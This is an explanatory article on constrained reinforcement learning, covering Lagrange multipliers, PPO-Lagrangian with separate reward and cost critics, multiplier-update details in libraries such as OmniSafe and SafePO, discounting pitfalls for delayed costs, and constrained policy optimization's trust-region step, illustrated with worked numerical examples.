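# Constrained reinforcement learning with separate cost critics and Lagrange multipliers

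## What is a constrained decision problem, and why count cost apart from reward?

Constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a decision-making system to do well at a task while keeping an unwanted effect, such as collisions or motor wear, under a set limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, which counts the unwanted events or rates their severity. The designer sets the limit on cost, and training aims to find the behavior that earns the most reward within that limit. Researchers have used the approach for robots, power grids, communication networks and finance, and more recently for language models.

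Most of these methods handle the cost limit by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward. The algorithm raises the weight while cost is above the limit and lowers it when cost is below. We need a few definitions to judge whether this works better than choosing a sensible fixed penalty at the start.

### A robot, a goal and some hazards

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, a small robot that can turn and drive has to reach a goal and should stay out of hazards, which are circular patches on the floor. Its sensors measure its own motion and detect where the goal and hazards are. These readings stand in for the *state*, the situation in which the robot has to act. The *policy* is the rule, in practice a neural network, that turns a state into probabilities over actions.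 An *episode* is one run, from a new random layout until time is up.

The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and more for reaching it, after which the goal moves. Separately, the simulator records a cost of 1 for every time step the robot spends in a hazard and 0 for every other step.

The sum of the rewards in an episode is the *return*. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The *value function* gives the expected return from a given state onwards if the robot keeps following its current policy.

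The *advantage* of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average in that state. Suppose the robot has stopped at the edge of a hazard with the goal on the far side. Its policy earns 8 units of reward on average from here, but driving straight across would earn 10, so driving across has an advantage of +2. The cost advantage is calculated the same way, using predictions from a separately trained function called the cost critic. If the policy incurs 3 units of cost on average from here and driving across incurs 9, the cost advantage of driving across is +6.

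If only reward counts, training should make driving across more likely, because it adds 2 units of reward. But it also adds 6 units of cost, so the cost outweighs the reward if each unit of cost counts for more than one third of a unit of reward.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal model of such tasks is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. With a single cost the problem reads

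$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where π is the policy, $J_R$ its expected return, $J_C$ its expected total cost over an episode, and d the cost limit. A policy that meets the limit is *feasible*.

In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Altman showed that when a problem has finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy uses the same rule at every time step, though it may have to randomize. If the problem is small and the transition probabilities are known, a linear program finds that policy. Its variables are the frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state, and both reward and cost are weighted sums of those frequencies. A robot with continuous sensors and unknown physics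 has neither a finite set of states nor known transition probabilities, so the field turned to learning from samples.

Discounting changes what the limit d means. Ray and colleagues leave both sums undiscounted, so a limit of 25 means at most 25 unsafe steps per episode on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step at time 100 counts for 0.37 of one at the start, so d is no longer a number of unsafe steps that someone could count by watching the robot.

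A limit on average cost also permits individual episodes with very high cost, provided that enough others stay low. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions that limit the probability of a high total cost, limit the mean of the worst outcomes, or apply a limit in every state separately, but the plain average is the usual choice.

### The limit as a price

The *Lagrangian* folds the limit into the objective:

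$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier λ converts cost into units of reward. If a policy exceeds the cost limit, the Lagrangian subtracts λ from its reward for each unit of excess.

To see why this recovers the original problem, we can imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then chooses λ to minimize L. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the expected return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best feasible one.

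For any fixed λ, the term λd does not depend on the policy, so maximizing L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step, and any standard algorithm can do it. The usual way to find λ is to add a small multiple of the measured excess, $J_C - d$, to it after each round of training, never letting it drop below zero.

A problem with one state and two actions shows why a constraint can require a random policy. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the risky action has reward 1 and cost 1. Each episode is a single choice, and the limit on expected cost is 0.3. If the policy takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the best feasible policy takes the risky action 30% of the time and earns 0.3 on average. No deterministic policy does as well, because always taking the risky action breaks the limit and never taking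 it earns 0. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, an optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. This example fits that result, with one constraint and one extra action.

The Lagrangian of the example is

$$L = p - \lambda(p - 0.3) = (1 - \lambda)\,p + 0.3\lambda$$

With any multiplier below 1, whether 0.01 or 0.99, the coefficient of p is positive and the best policy is to take the risk every time, which incurs more than three times the permitted cost. With any multiplier above 1, whether 1.01 or 100, the coefficient is negative and the best policy is never to take the risk, which leaves the whole cost allowance unused. At exactly 1, all policies score the same, so maximizing the objective doesn't identify the right one.

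The multiplier of 1 still tells us how much reward a looser limit would add. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the best attainable reward from 0.3 to 0.4, so each unit of extra allowance adds one unit of reward. Once the limit is 1 or higher, even constant risk-taking is feasible, so extra allowance adds no reward and the correct multiplier is 0.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a less artificial example with the same structure, in which a robot must divide its time among several places. No fixed weighting of the visits singles out a policy that meets the requirements, but continually changing the weights can meet them on average over time. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) makes the more general point that a single fixed reward function cannot express every goal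 in the class that includes constrained problems.

### What separate accounting buys

The practical argument for counting cost apart from reward is that the designer can set a limit in meaningful units. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and fares are high, the car may earn more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. Regulators and insurers can discuss a collision rate, but they can't assess a fine of 40 reward units per collision because nobody can say before training what rate it will produce.

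Video games are a lower-stakes example. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the designer of a game character state directly how often certain events should happen. In its experiments, hand-built reward functions worked poorly as the desired behavior grew more complex.

Stating a limit also helps with accountability. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a finished system either meets a stated limit or doesn't. Relaxing the limit is a visible change, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning.

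Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A constraint can represent this point directly as the limit d, which a fixed penalty cannot do. In the two-action problem with the limit raised to 1, the correct multiplier is 0 and the policy may take the risk freely. A fixed penalty of 2 would still suppress every risk, giving up all the reward for a reduction in cost that the limit doesn't require. The argument plausibly holds for time spent near an obstacle, but not for injuries to people, because a designer who wants as few as possible has no natural threshold to set. Ramirez and colleagues concede this when they recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold.

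Another weakness of a fixed penalty weight is that its effect depends on the scale of the reward. If we multiply the reward in the two-action problem by ten, the risky action brings 10, and a fixed penalty of 5, which used to rule that action out, now makes it the better choice every time. The answer to the constrained problem is still 30%, because the limit applies only to cost. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) list this invariance among the merits of their algorithm in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, an early deep-learning method with an adjustable multiplier.

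Rescaling the reward doesn't change the solution, but it can slow the search for it. Suppose λ starts at 0 and each update adds a tenth of the excess cost. While the policy takes every risk, the excess is 0.7, so λ rises by 0.07 per update and passes the critical value of 1 after 15 updates. If the reward is multiplied by ten, the critical value becomes 10 and λ needs 143 updates to pass it. For this sort of reason, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) added a correction for the relative scales of reward and cost in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

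Counting cost separately from reward does not guarantee that the cost function measures the right thing. Ray and colleagues address the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behavior from the reward function to the cost function. They argue, partly as conjecture, that a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" stays relevant whatever the robot is building, so it should transfer between tasks better than a reward function does. That seems reasonable for physical contact but less obvious for harms that depend on context.

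### The same Lagrangian, and the search for the price

Once training is over, the constraint adds little that a well-chosen fixed penalty would not. At the optimum, a constrained learner maximizes r − λc at the final value of λ, and a learner that used that value from the start maximizes the same objective. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) states that the penalized and constrained problems have the same solution when the multiplier is fixed at its optimal value. The two-action example shows that this equivalence needs some care where policies tie, and guarantees about multipliers are a separate subject. The benefit of an adjustable multiplier is that training can find the right value of λ, so nobody has to guess it in advance.

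That gain can be large. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots under a limit of 25% on average motor torque and compared their adaptive method with fixed penalties. A penalty coefficient of 0.1 worked well on the four-legged ant but left the swimmer at 32.8% and the humanoid at 28.5%, both over the limit. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, the same coefficient cut torque to 13.9% but ruined performance, with reward falling to −0.4 from about 2,990 without a penalty. Raising the coefficient to 100 increased the humanoid's torque to 30.5%. With the adaptive multiplier, torque ended between 15.2% and 26.7% on all six robots, slightly over the limit on three of them, and the half-cheetah kept a reward of about 1,547.

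Ramirez and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison outside reinforcement learning, on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54% or less and the six largest gave 75% or more, so none hit the 70% target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier, 15 hit it. They acknowledge that a finer grid might well have found a good coefficient, but each extra coefficient requires another full training run. In a second task, which required a network to work without half of its parameters, a search by repeated halving took seven runs to find an acceptable penalty, while an adjustable multiplier can meet the constraint in one run.

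Spoor and colleagues searched for the best fixed multiplier on eight robot tasks similar to the one above. For each task, they trained policies with 25 multiplier values between 0.1 and 10, repeating each value ten times, for a total of 250 runs. The best value varied strongly with the task and the cost limit. In a circling task with a limit of 25, the chosen value gave a return of 45.2, compared with 41.8 for the ordinary adjustable multiplier. But its average cost was only 4.8, much further from the limit than the adjustable multiplier's 19.9. In a box-pushing task with the same limit, the chosen value gave an average cost of 28.1, which exceeded the limit.

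## How does PPO-Lagrangian train a policy with a separate cost critic?

PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty on cost to proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy through many small changes. John Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Ray and colleagues combined it with a Lagrange multiplier and named the result PPO-Lagrangian. Spoor and colleagues call PPO the most widely used algorithm for Lagrangian methods in practice.

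One iteration of training goes like this:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, and record the state, action, reward and cost at every step.
2. Average the total cost per episode to estimate $J_C$.
3. Estimate two advantages for every recorded action, $A_R$ for reward and $A_C$ for cost, with the help of two critics.
4. Merge them into a single number, $(A_R - \lambda A_C)/(1+\lambda)$.
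5. Make actions with a positive merged advantage more likely and the others less likely, within PPO's limits on change, and refit both critics to the new data.
6. Set λ to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(J_C - d))$, where η is a step size.

The algorithm then discards the data and starts again with the new policy.

Implementations differ on whether they update the multiplier (step 6) before or after the policy. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the open-source library OmniSafe, describes updating the multiplier after the policy, but the code it lists updates the multiplier first. Stooke and colleagues also update λ first, so the policy update uses a λ based on the latest costs rather than those from the previous iteration.

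The estimate of $J_C$ in step 2 is rough because it averages only a few episodes. Ray and colleagues collect 30,000 steps per iteration for their simpler robots, or 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. Stooke and colleagues collect 13,312 steps, so only about 13 episodes end in each batch. Any noise in these averages passes directly into λ.

### From recorded steps to advantages

Each critic is a neural network that learns a value function, $V_R$ for reward or $V_C$ for cost. Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's predictions and targets computed from the recorded episodes. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a PPO iteration in which the algorithm first estimates the advantages, then updates the policy and the critic in an inner loop. The advantages are therefore computed using critics fitted to earlier batches.

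The building block of an advantage estimate is the *residual*, the difference between what the critic predicted before a step and what it predicts afterwards, counting the cost of the step itself:

$$\delta_t = c_t + \gamma V_C(s_{t+1}) - V_C(s_t)$$

The robot at the edge of the hazard incurs 3 units of cost on average under its policy, and 9 if it drives across. When it starts to cross, its first step is still outside the hazard and incurs no cost, but an accurate cost critic's prediction rises from 3 to 9. With a discount factor of 0.99, the residual is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 3 = 5.91, close to the full cost advantage of 6, although the robot has not yet entered the hazard. When the robot later incurs the predicted costs, the residuals for those steps are near zero.

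An inaccurate critic gives misleading residuals, so it is safer to rely partly on the costs that actually followed. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), does this by adding up later residuals with shrinking weights:

$$A_C = \delta_t + (\gamma\kappa)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\kappa)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

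The parameter κ lies between 0 and 1. The literature usually calls it λ, which is easily confused with the multiplier. At κ = 0, only the first residual remains, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the critic. At κ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the discounted sum of the recorded costs minus the prediction for the starting state. This estimate has little bias but a lot of noise, because it includes every chance event in the episode, whether or not the action caused it. Spoor and colleagues and SafePO, another library of constrained algorithms, set κ to 0.95 for both reward and cost, and Stooke and colleagues set it to 0.97.

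The reward advantage follows from the same formula, with r in place of c and $V_R$ in place of $V_C$.

### The merged advantage and the clipped step

For driving across the hazard, $A_R$ = 2 and $A_C$ = 6. The merged advantage depends on the multiplier:

| λ | $A_R - \lambda A_C$ | after dividing by 1 + λ | weight on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | −4 | −2 | 50% |
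| 10 | −58 | −5.27 | 9% |
| 100 | −598 | −5.92 | 1% |

Dividing by 1 + λ turns the difference into a weighted average of $A_R$ and $-A_C$, with weights 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). Its magnitude therefore never exceeds the larger of $|A_R|$ and $|A_C|$, however large λ gets. Stooke and colleagues introduce the division because a large λ otherwise makes network updates too large and destabilizes learning. For a fixed λ, the division doesn't change which policy is best, since dividing an objective by a positive constant doesn't reorder the policies.

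Dividing the combined advantage by 1 + λ makes each further increase in λ have less effect. Moving λ from 0 to 1 shifts half of the total weight from reward to cost, while moving it from 10 to 11 shifts less than 1%. At λ = 100 the policy hardly learns from reward, and λ has to fall a long way before that changes.

PPO then compares the probability of each recorded action under the new policy with its probability under the policy that collected the data. Writing ρ for the ratio of new to old and A for the merged advantage, it maximizes the average over all recorded actions of

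$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearer end of it. With the common setting ε = 0.2 the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the old policy drove across with a probability of 0.30. If A is positive, the objective grows as that probability rises to 0.36 and is flat from there on. If A is negative, it grows as the probability falls to 0.24 and is flat below.

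The minimum in the formula matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If A is positive but the probability has dropped to 0.15, the ratio is 0.5. The unclipped term, 0.5A, is then smaller than the clipped term, 0.8A, so the minimum is the unclipped term, and the objective still improves as the probability recovers.

PPO uses the clip because the advantages describe the old policy and become less reliable as the new policy drifts away from it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* warns that maximizing the unclipped objective would lead to an excessively large update. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to a trust region that takes little compute. A trust region is an explicit bound on how far the policy may move in one update. Clipping only approximates this bound because it removes the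 incentive to move further but doesn't prevent it. Changes made for the sake of other actions can still move a probability outside the range.

The division by 1 + λ is needed even with the clip. At the start of each iteration, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. The first gradient is proportional to the merged advantage, so without the division it would be about a hundred times larger at λ = 100.

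Stooke and colleagues clip the reward and cost terms separately, whereas SafePO and OmniSafe merge the advantages first. Standardization, which divides the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation, matters more. OmniSafe has separate switches for standardizing reward and cost advantages. If both are on, the final λ no longer measures units of reward per unit of cost. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for reward advantages and 0.5 for cost advantages. The difference $A_R - \lambda A_C$ becomes $A_R/2 - \lambda A_C/0.5$, which is half of $A_R - 4\lambda A_C$, so a multiplier of 1 weights cost as a multiplier of 4 would without standardization. Constrained training can still work, because the update keeps adjusting λ until the cost meets its limit.

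### How far does the multiplier move?

The update formula looks simple enough to check by hand, and the example in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* supplies the numbers. The cost limit is 25, λ starts at 0.001, the step size is 0.035 and the measured cost is 50. The formula gives

$$\lambda = 0.001 + 0.035 \times (50 - 25) = 0.876$$

SafePO's documentation states that its code instead updates the multiplier with Adam, a standard optimizer that divides each step by a running measure of how large recent gradients have been. On the first update, the only gradient is the current one, so the division cancels its size and leaves a step of about 0.035, which brings λ to about 0.036.

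For the robot at the hazard, this difference reverses the first policy update. The merged advantage of driving across changes from positive to negative as λ rises past 1/3. At λ = 0.876 it is −1.74, so the policy becomes less likely to drive across. At λ = 0.036 it is +1.72, so the policy becomes more likely to drive across, even though cost in that batch was twice the limit. If cost stays at 50, Adam takes ten updates to raise λ above 1/3, which is 200,000 training steps at the 20,000 steps per iteration that Spoor and colleagues use.

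Adam also changes how the multiplier responds to the size of a violation. If the measured cost had been 500, the plain formula would have raised λ to 16.6, but Adam's first step would still have been 0.035. This protects training from a single terrible batch, but it also slows the response when the policy is far over the limit. Adam's steps also carry momentum, so λ can keep rising for several updates after cost has dropped below the limit, which adds to the oscillation common in these methods.

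Implementations commonly train the policy network with Adam too. Because Adam cancels any constant factor in the gradient, the division by 1 + λ probably matters most in those implementations while λ is changing quickly.

A program may update the multiplier differently from the published formula. In the OmniSafe source code, the comment above the multiplier update gives the plain formula, but the code below it defines a loss, $-\lambda(J_C - d)$, and takes one step with the configured optimizer. It then resets λ to zero if it is negative. FSRL, a third library, instead uses a PID rule, which combines the current excess $J_C - d$, its running sum and its rate of change. This rule reduces to the plain gradient step when only the running sum is active. Copying a step size of 0.035 from one library to another could therefore make the multiplier move 25 times as far.

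The multiplier's starting value also varies. It is 0.001 in SafePO's example, 1.0 in the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, and 0 in the robot experiments of Tessler and colleagues. OmniSafe's documentation warns that the method is sensitive to both the starting value and the step size. If either is large, reward may be low, and small values may lead to constraint violations.

### One critic or two?

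The method described so far doesn't require a separate cost critic, because a single critic could predict the discounted sum of the penalized reward r − λc. Reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), the algorithm of Tessler and colleagues, uses a single critic this way. At each step it subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and trains the critic and the policy on the result. At the end of each episode it compares the recorded constraint value with the limit and adjusts λ.

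On paper the two designs are identical. Expected values add up, so when reward and cost share a discount factor,

$$V_{r-\lambda c}(s) = V_R(s) - \lambda V_C(s)$$

GAE is also a weighted sum, so the merged advantages match too if the critics are exact. In that case, a second critic would only add computation.

RCPO's critic combines reward and cost, so its target changes whenever λ does. Suppose the policy earns 8 units of reward and incurs 3 units of cost from a given state. The combined critic should output 6.5 at λ = 0.5 and 5 at λ = 1. If λ jumps from 0.5 to 1, the critic still outputs 6.5 until training corrects it. Separate reward and cost critics output 8 and 3 before and after the jump, so the program can immediately compute 8 − 1 × 3 = 5. They need retraining only when the policy changes, as any critic does.

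If the outdated output were too high by the same amount in every state, it would do little harm, because a residual subtracts one prediction from another. The harm comes from states that differ in expected cost. Writing out the residual for a combined critic that is still correct for the old multiplier gives

$$\delta_R - \lambda_{\text{new}}\, c_t - \lambda_{\text{old}}\bigl(\gamma V_C(s_{t+1}) - V_C(s_t)\bigr)$$

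where $\delta_R$ is the residual for reward alone. The cost of the present step enters at the new price, and all predicted later cost enters at the old one.

In the hazard example, the robot's first step towards the hazard has a reward residual of 2 and a cost residual of 5.91, all of it predicted cost. Suppose λ has just risen from 0.001 to 0.876, as in the plain gradient step above. The correct residual is 2 − 0.876 × 5.91 = −3.18, but the outdated combined critic gives 2 − 0.001 × 5.91 = 1.99, so training would encourage an action that the new λ should discourage. With Adam's smaller step, λ rises only to 0.036 and the correct residual is 1.79, so the error hardly matters. GAE reduces the error further for costs in the next 15 steps or so, because it multiplies those recorded costs directly by the new λ.

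The case for separate critics depends on how fast λ changes. Tessler and colleagues deliberately keep it slow. Their convergence proof requires the critic to learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all, so that the critic has in effect adjusted to the current λ before λ changes noticeably. In their robot experiments, the step size for λ is 0.0000005 and the constraint is a fraction of the maximum torque, so λ barely changes between updates. A single critic seems adequate under those conditions. But Stooke and colleagues point out that with a slow multiplier, the policy may break the limit for many iterations before the penalty takes full effect. They wanted a multiplier that responds quickly, and they give its rapid changes as their reason for training separate critics. They didn't test that choice on its own, since their experiments vary the multiplier rule but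 always use both critics.

There is better evidence that some learned prediction of cost helps. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with a direct Lagrangian method that estimates the constraint's effect from complete episodes, without a critic. In their task, a rover crosses a small grid to reach a goal and may crash into rocks, and shorter routes pass more rocks. RCPO learned faster and varied less between runs, whether the probability of a crash was limited to 1% or 50%. This result favors critics over raw episode totals, but it doesn't show whether one critic or two is better.

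Separate critics also make training easier to diagnose. The cost critic estimates future cost directly, so a designer can see where the policy is likely to incur high costs. A combined value doesn't show this, because a value of 5 might come from 8 units of reward minus 3 of cost, or from 20 minus 15.

The second critic adds another source of error, since λ multiplies any mistake in $V_C$ when the program combines the advantages. It doesn't have to add much computation, because both critics can share parameters with the policy network, as they do in the experiments of Stooke and colleagues.

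### Costs that arrive late

The reward and cost critics can also use different discount factors, which a single critic trained on r − λc cannot. This matters when an action causes cost much later.

Suppose an action leads to one unit of cost 200 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an accurate critic, that unit has a weight of 0.99^200 = 0.134 in the action's cost advantage. The critic's prediction jumps as soon as the robot takes the action, so the first residual contains the full 0.134.

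If the cost critic has not learned the connection, the cost appears in the residuals only when it occurs. GAE with κ = 0.95 gives the residual 200 steps ahead a weight of (0.99 × 0.95)^200, or about 5 in a million, which is too small to distinguish from noise in any training run. Raising κ to 0.97, as Stooke and colleagues do, increases the weight to about 3 in 10,000, which is still very small.

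In between, the signal shrinks by 5% for every step that passes before the critic's prediction changes. If the prediction first reflects the danger 20 steps after the action, the action receives a signal of 0.134 × 0.95^20 = 0.048. The policy therefore depends almost entirely on the cost critic to learn about costs that arrive late, and with a poor critic it learns very little about them.

The multiplier update avoids this difficulty because it uses the undiscounted total cost of whole episodes. Ray and colleagues set their limit on this total, as do Stooke and colleagues, who use a discount factor of 0.99 for learning. OmniSafe also updates the multiplier with the logged episode cost. The policy and the multiplier therefore respond to different quantities.

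PPO-Lagrangian updates λ using recorded episode costs partly because the cost critic's discounted predictions are on a different scale from the limit. Suppose a policy incurs 25 units of cost per episode, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, or 0.025 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the cost critic should predict about 2.5. If a program compared the critic's predictions with the limit of 25, the constraint would appear satisfied until the true cost reached 250 per episode.

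Raising λ when the measured cost exceeds the limit doesn't guarantee that the policy's cost will fall. For example, a robot might have to choose between two routes with equal reward. One costs 1 unit immediately, and the other costs 5 units after 200 steps. The limit is 2, so only the first route is feasible. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted cost of the second route is 5 × 0.134 = 0.67, which is less than 1, so the policy learns to take it. The measured cost isn't discounted, so it is 5, which is over the limit, and λ rises. A higher λ puts more weight on discounted cost, which pushes the policy further toward the second route. λ keeps rising, and the policy never becomes feasible.

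RCPO, by Tessler and colleagues, has the same mismatch, since it trains the policy on a discounted penalty and adjusts λ on the original constraint. Their proof that it ends at a feasible policy assumes that every local minimum of the discounted penalty satisfies the original limit. They give the example of a robot with a limit on average torque. Applying no torque minimizes the discounted penalty and also meets the limit, so reducing the penalty far enough leads to a feasible policy. The choice between two routes violates the assumption, because the route with the lower discounted cost breaks the limit. When the assumption fails, they suggest estimating the effect on the true constraint from complete episodes, which is noisier than using a critic.

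It is hard to say how often real tasks resemble the two routes. In Safety Gym, the cost of entering a hazard usually arrives within a few dozen steps of the decision, and a cost 30 steps away still has a weight of 0.74, so the mismatch seems mild there. It should grow with the delay between an action and its consequences.

With a separate cost critic, the designer can shrink the mismatch by choosing a higher discount factor for cost than for reward. OmniSafe has a setting for this, although Spoor and colleagues leave both factors at 0.99. With a cost discount factor of 0.999, a cost 200 steps away has a weight of 0.82 instead of 0.134. The second route then has a discounted cost of 4.1, and the policy learns to take the first route. If the cost discount factor were 1, the policy and the multiplier would respond to the same total cost.

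With the higher discount factor, the critic has to predict costs over hundreds of steps. Those costs depend on many later actions and chance events, so the critic's targets are noisier and it is harder to train. Without discounting, expected cost also depends on how much of the episode remains, which the robot's sensors may not show. Raising the discount factor doesn't remove the dependence on the critic, because with κ still at 0.95, a recorded cost 200 steps ahead has a direct weight of only about 3 in 100,000.

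## How does constrained policy optimization enforce a limit at each update?

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) predicts the cost of a new policy before adopting it, and looks for the update that earns the most reward while keeping predicted cost within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian, by contrast, raises λ after measured cost exceeds the limit, and the policy changes over the next iterations. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented CPO as the first general-purpose method for constrained reinforcement learning with guarantees of near-constraint satisfaction at every iteration. They had in mind cases such as a factory robot arm, which can hurt people nearby while it is still learning, even if the finished policy is safe.

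### Predicting the cost of a policy before running it

The algorithm has data only from its current policy, $\pi_k$. An exact identity relates the cost of any other policy π to that of the current one:

$$J_C(\pi) = J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here $J_C$ is the discounted cost, $A_C$ is the cost advantage under the current policy, and $d^{\pi}$ is the distribution of states that $\pi$ visits, with later states weighted less. The new policy's cost equals the current policy's cost plus the cost advantages of all the actions the new policy takes. The factor $1/(1 - \gamma)$ turns an average per step into a total.

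The identity depends on which states the new policy visits, and finding those would require running it. CPO instead uses the states that the current policy visited. It can then reweight the recorded actions by the ratio of their probabilities under the new and current policies, as PPO does, so the prediction requires no new data.

The substitution works well only if the two policies are similar enough to visit similar states, so CPO also limits how far the policy may move:

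$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_R(s,a)\bigr]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

The last condition defines the trust region using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In a single state, it is the sum of π(a) log(π(a)/π_k(a)) over actions, and the bar denotes an average over visited states. Suppose the robot at the edge of the hazard drives across with a probability of 0.30. Raising that to 0.36 gives a KL divergence of 0.008 in that state, and raising it to 0.37 gives 0.011. Achiam and colleagues use δ = 0.01, so the trust region permits about as much change as PPO's clip does.

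CPO takes its trust region from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced TRPO. The paper's theory uses a limit on KL divergence in every state, but the practical algorithm limits the average across states, which performed about as well in the paper's experiments. A policy can therefore change a lot in a few states if it changes little in the others.

### Solving for the step

A neural network has too many parameters to solve this problem directly. But if the trust region is small, simple approximations are accurate inside it. Let x be the change in the network's parameters, g the gradient of predicted return, b the gradient of predicted cost, and $e = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ the current excess over the limit. CPO solves

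$$\max_x\ g^T x \quad \text{subject to}\quad e + b^T x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\, x^T H x \le \delta$$

Reward and cost are now linear in x. The KL divergence is zero and at its minimum when the policy doesn't change, so it has no linear term and is approximated as quadratic. H is the matrix of its second derivatives.

Give the cost constraint a multiplier λ and the trust region a multiplier μ. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

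$$x = \frac{1}{\mu}\,H^{-1}(g - \lambda b)$$

The direction g − λb is the same compromise between reward and cost that PPO-Lagrangian makes. CPO differs in how it finds λ. Substituting x back into the Lagrangian leaves a *dual problem* with only two unknowns, λ and μ, however many parameters the network has. With one cost, this problem has a closed-form solution. If $\langle u, v\rangle$ stands for the product $u^T H^{-1} v$ of any two vectors, the multipliers when both constraints bind are

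$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{\langle g,g\rangle - \langle g,b\rangle^2/\langle b,b\rangle}{2\delta - e^2/\langle b,b\rangle}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\langle g,b\rangle + \mu e}{\langle b,b\rangle}$$

If the best step for reward already keeps to the cost limit, λ is 0.

A policy with two parameters shows how the step depends on the current cost. Let the cost limit be 25, g = (6, 8) and b = (0, 10), so only the second parameter affects cost. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, so the step can be at most 0.1 long.

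| current cost | λ | step | change in reward | predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.8 | 0 | (0.06, 0.08) | +1.00 | 24.6 |
| 24.4 | 0.35 | (0.08, 0.06) | +0.96 | 25.0 |
| 25.0 | 0.80 | (0.10, 0) | +0.60 | 25.0 |
| 25.6 | 1.25 | (0.08, −0.06) | 0 | 25.0 |
| 26.2 | no solution | (0, −0.10) | −0.80 | 25.2 |

When the cost is 23.8, CPO can take the step that most improves reward without exceeding the limit. At 24.4, the same step would raise the cost to 25.2, which is over the limit, so CPO changes the step's direction slightly and gives up 0.04 of reward. At 25.6, the cost is already over the limit, so CPO uses the whole step to reduce it, and reward doesn't improve.

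At 26.2 the problem has no solution, because no step of length 0.1 can lower cost by more than 1. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and lowers cost as fast as the trust region permits:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^T H^{-1} b}}\;H^{-1} b$$

In the example this brings cost to 25.2, from which the next update has a solution again.

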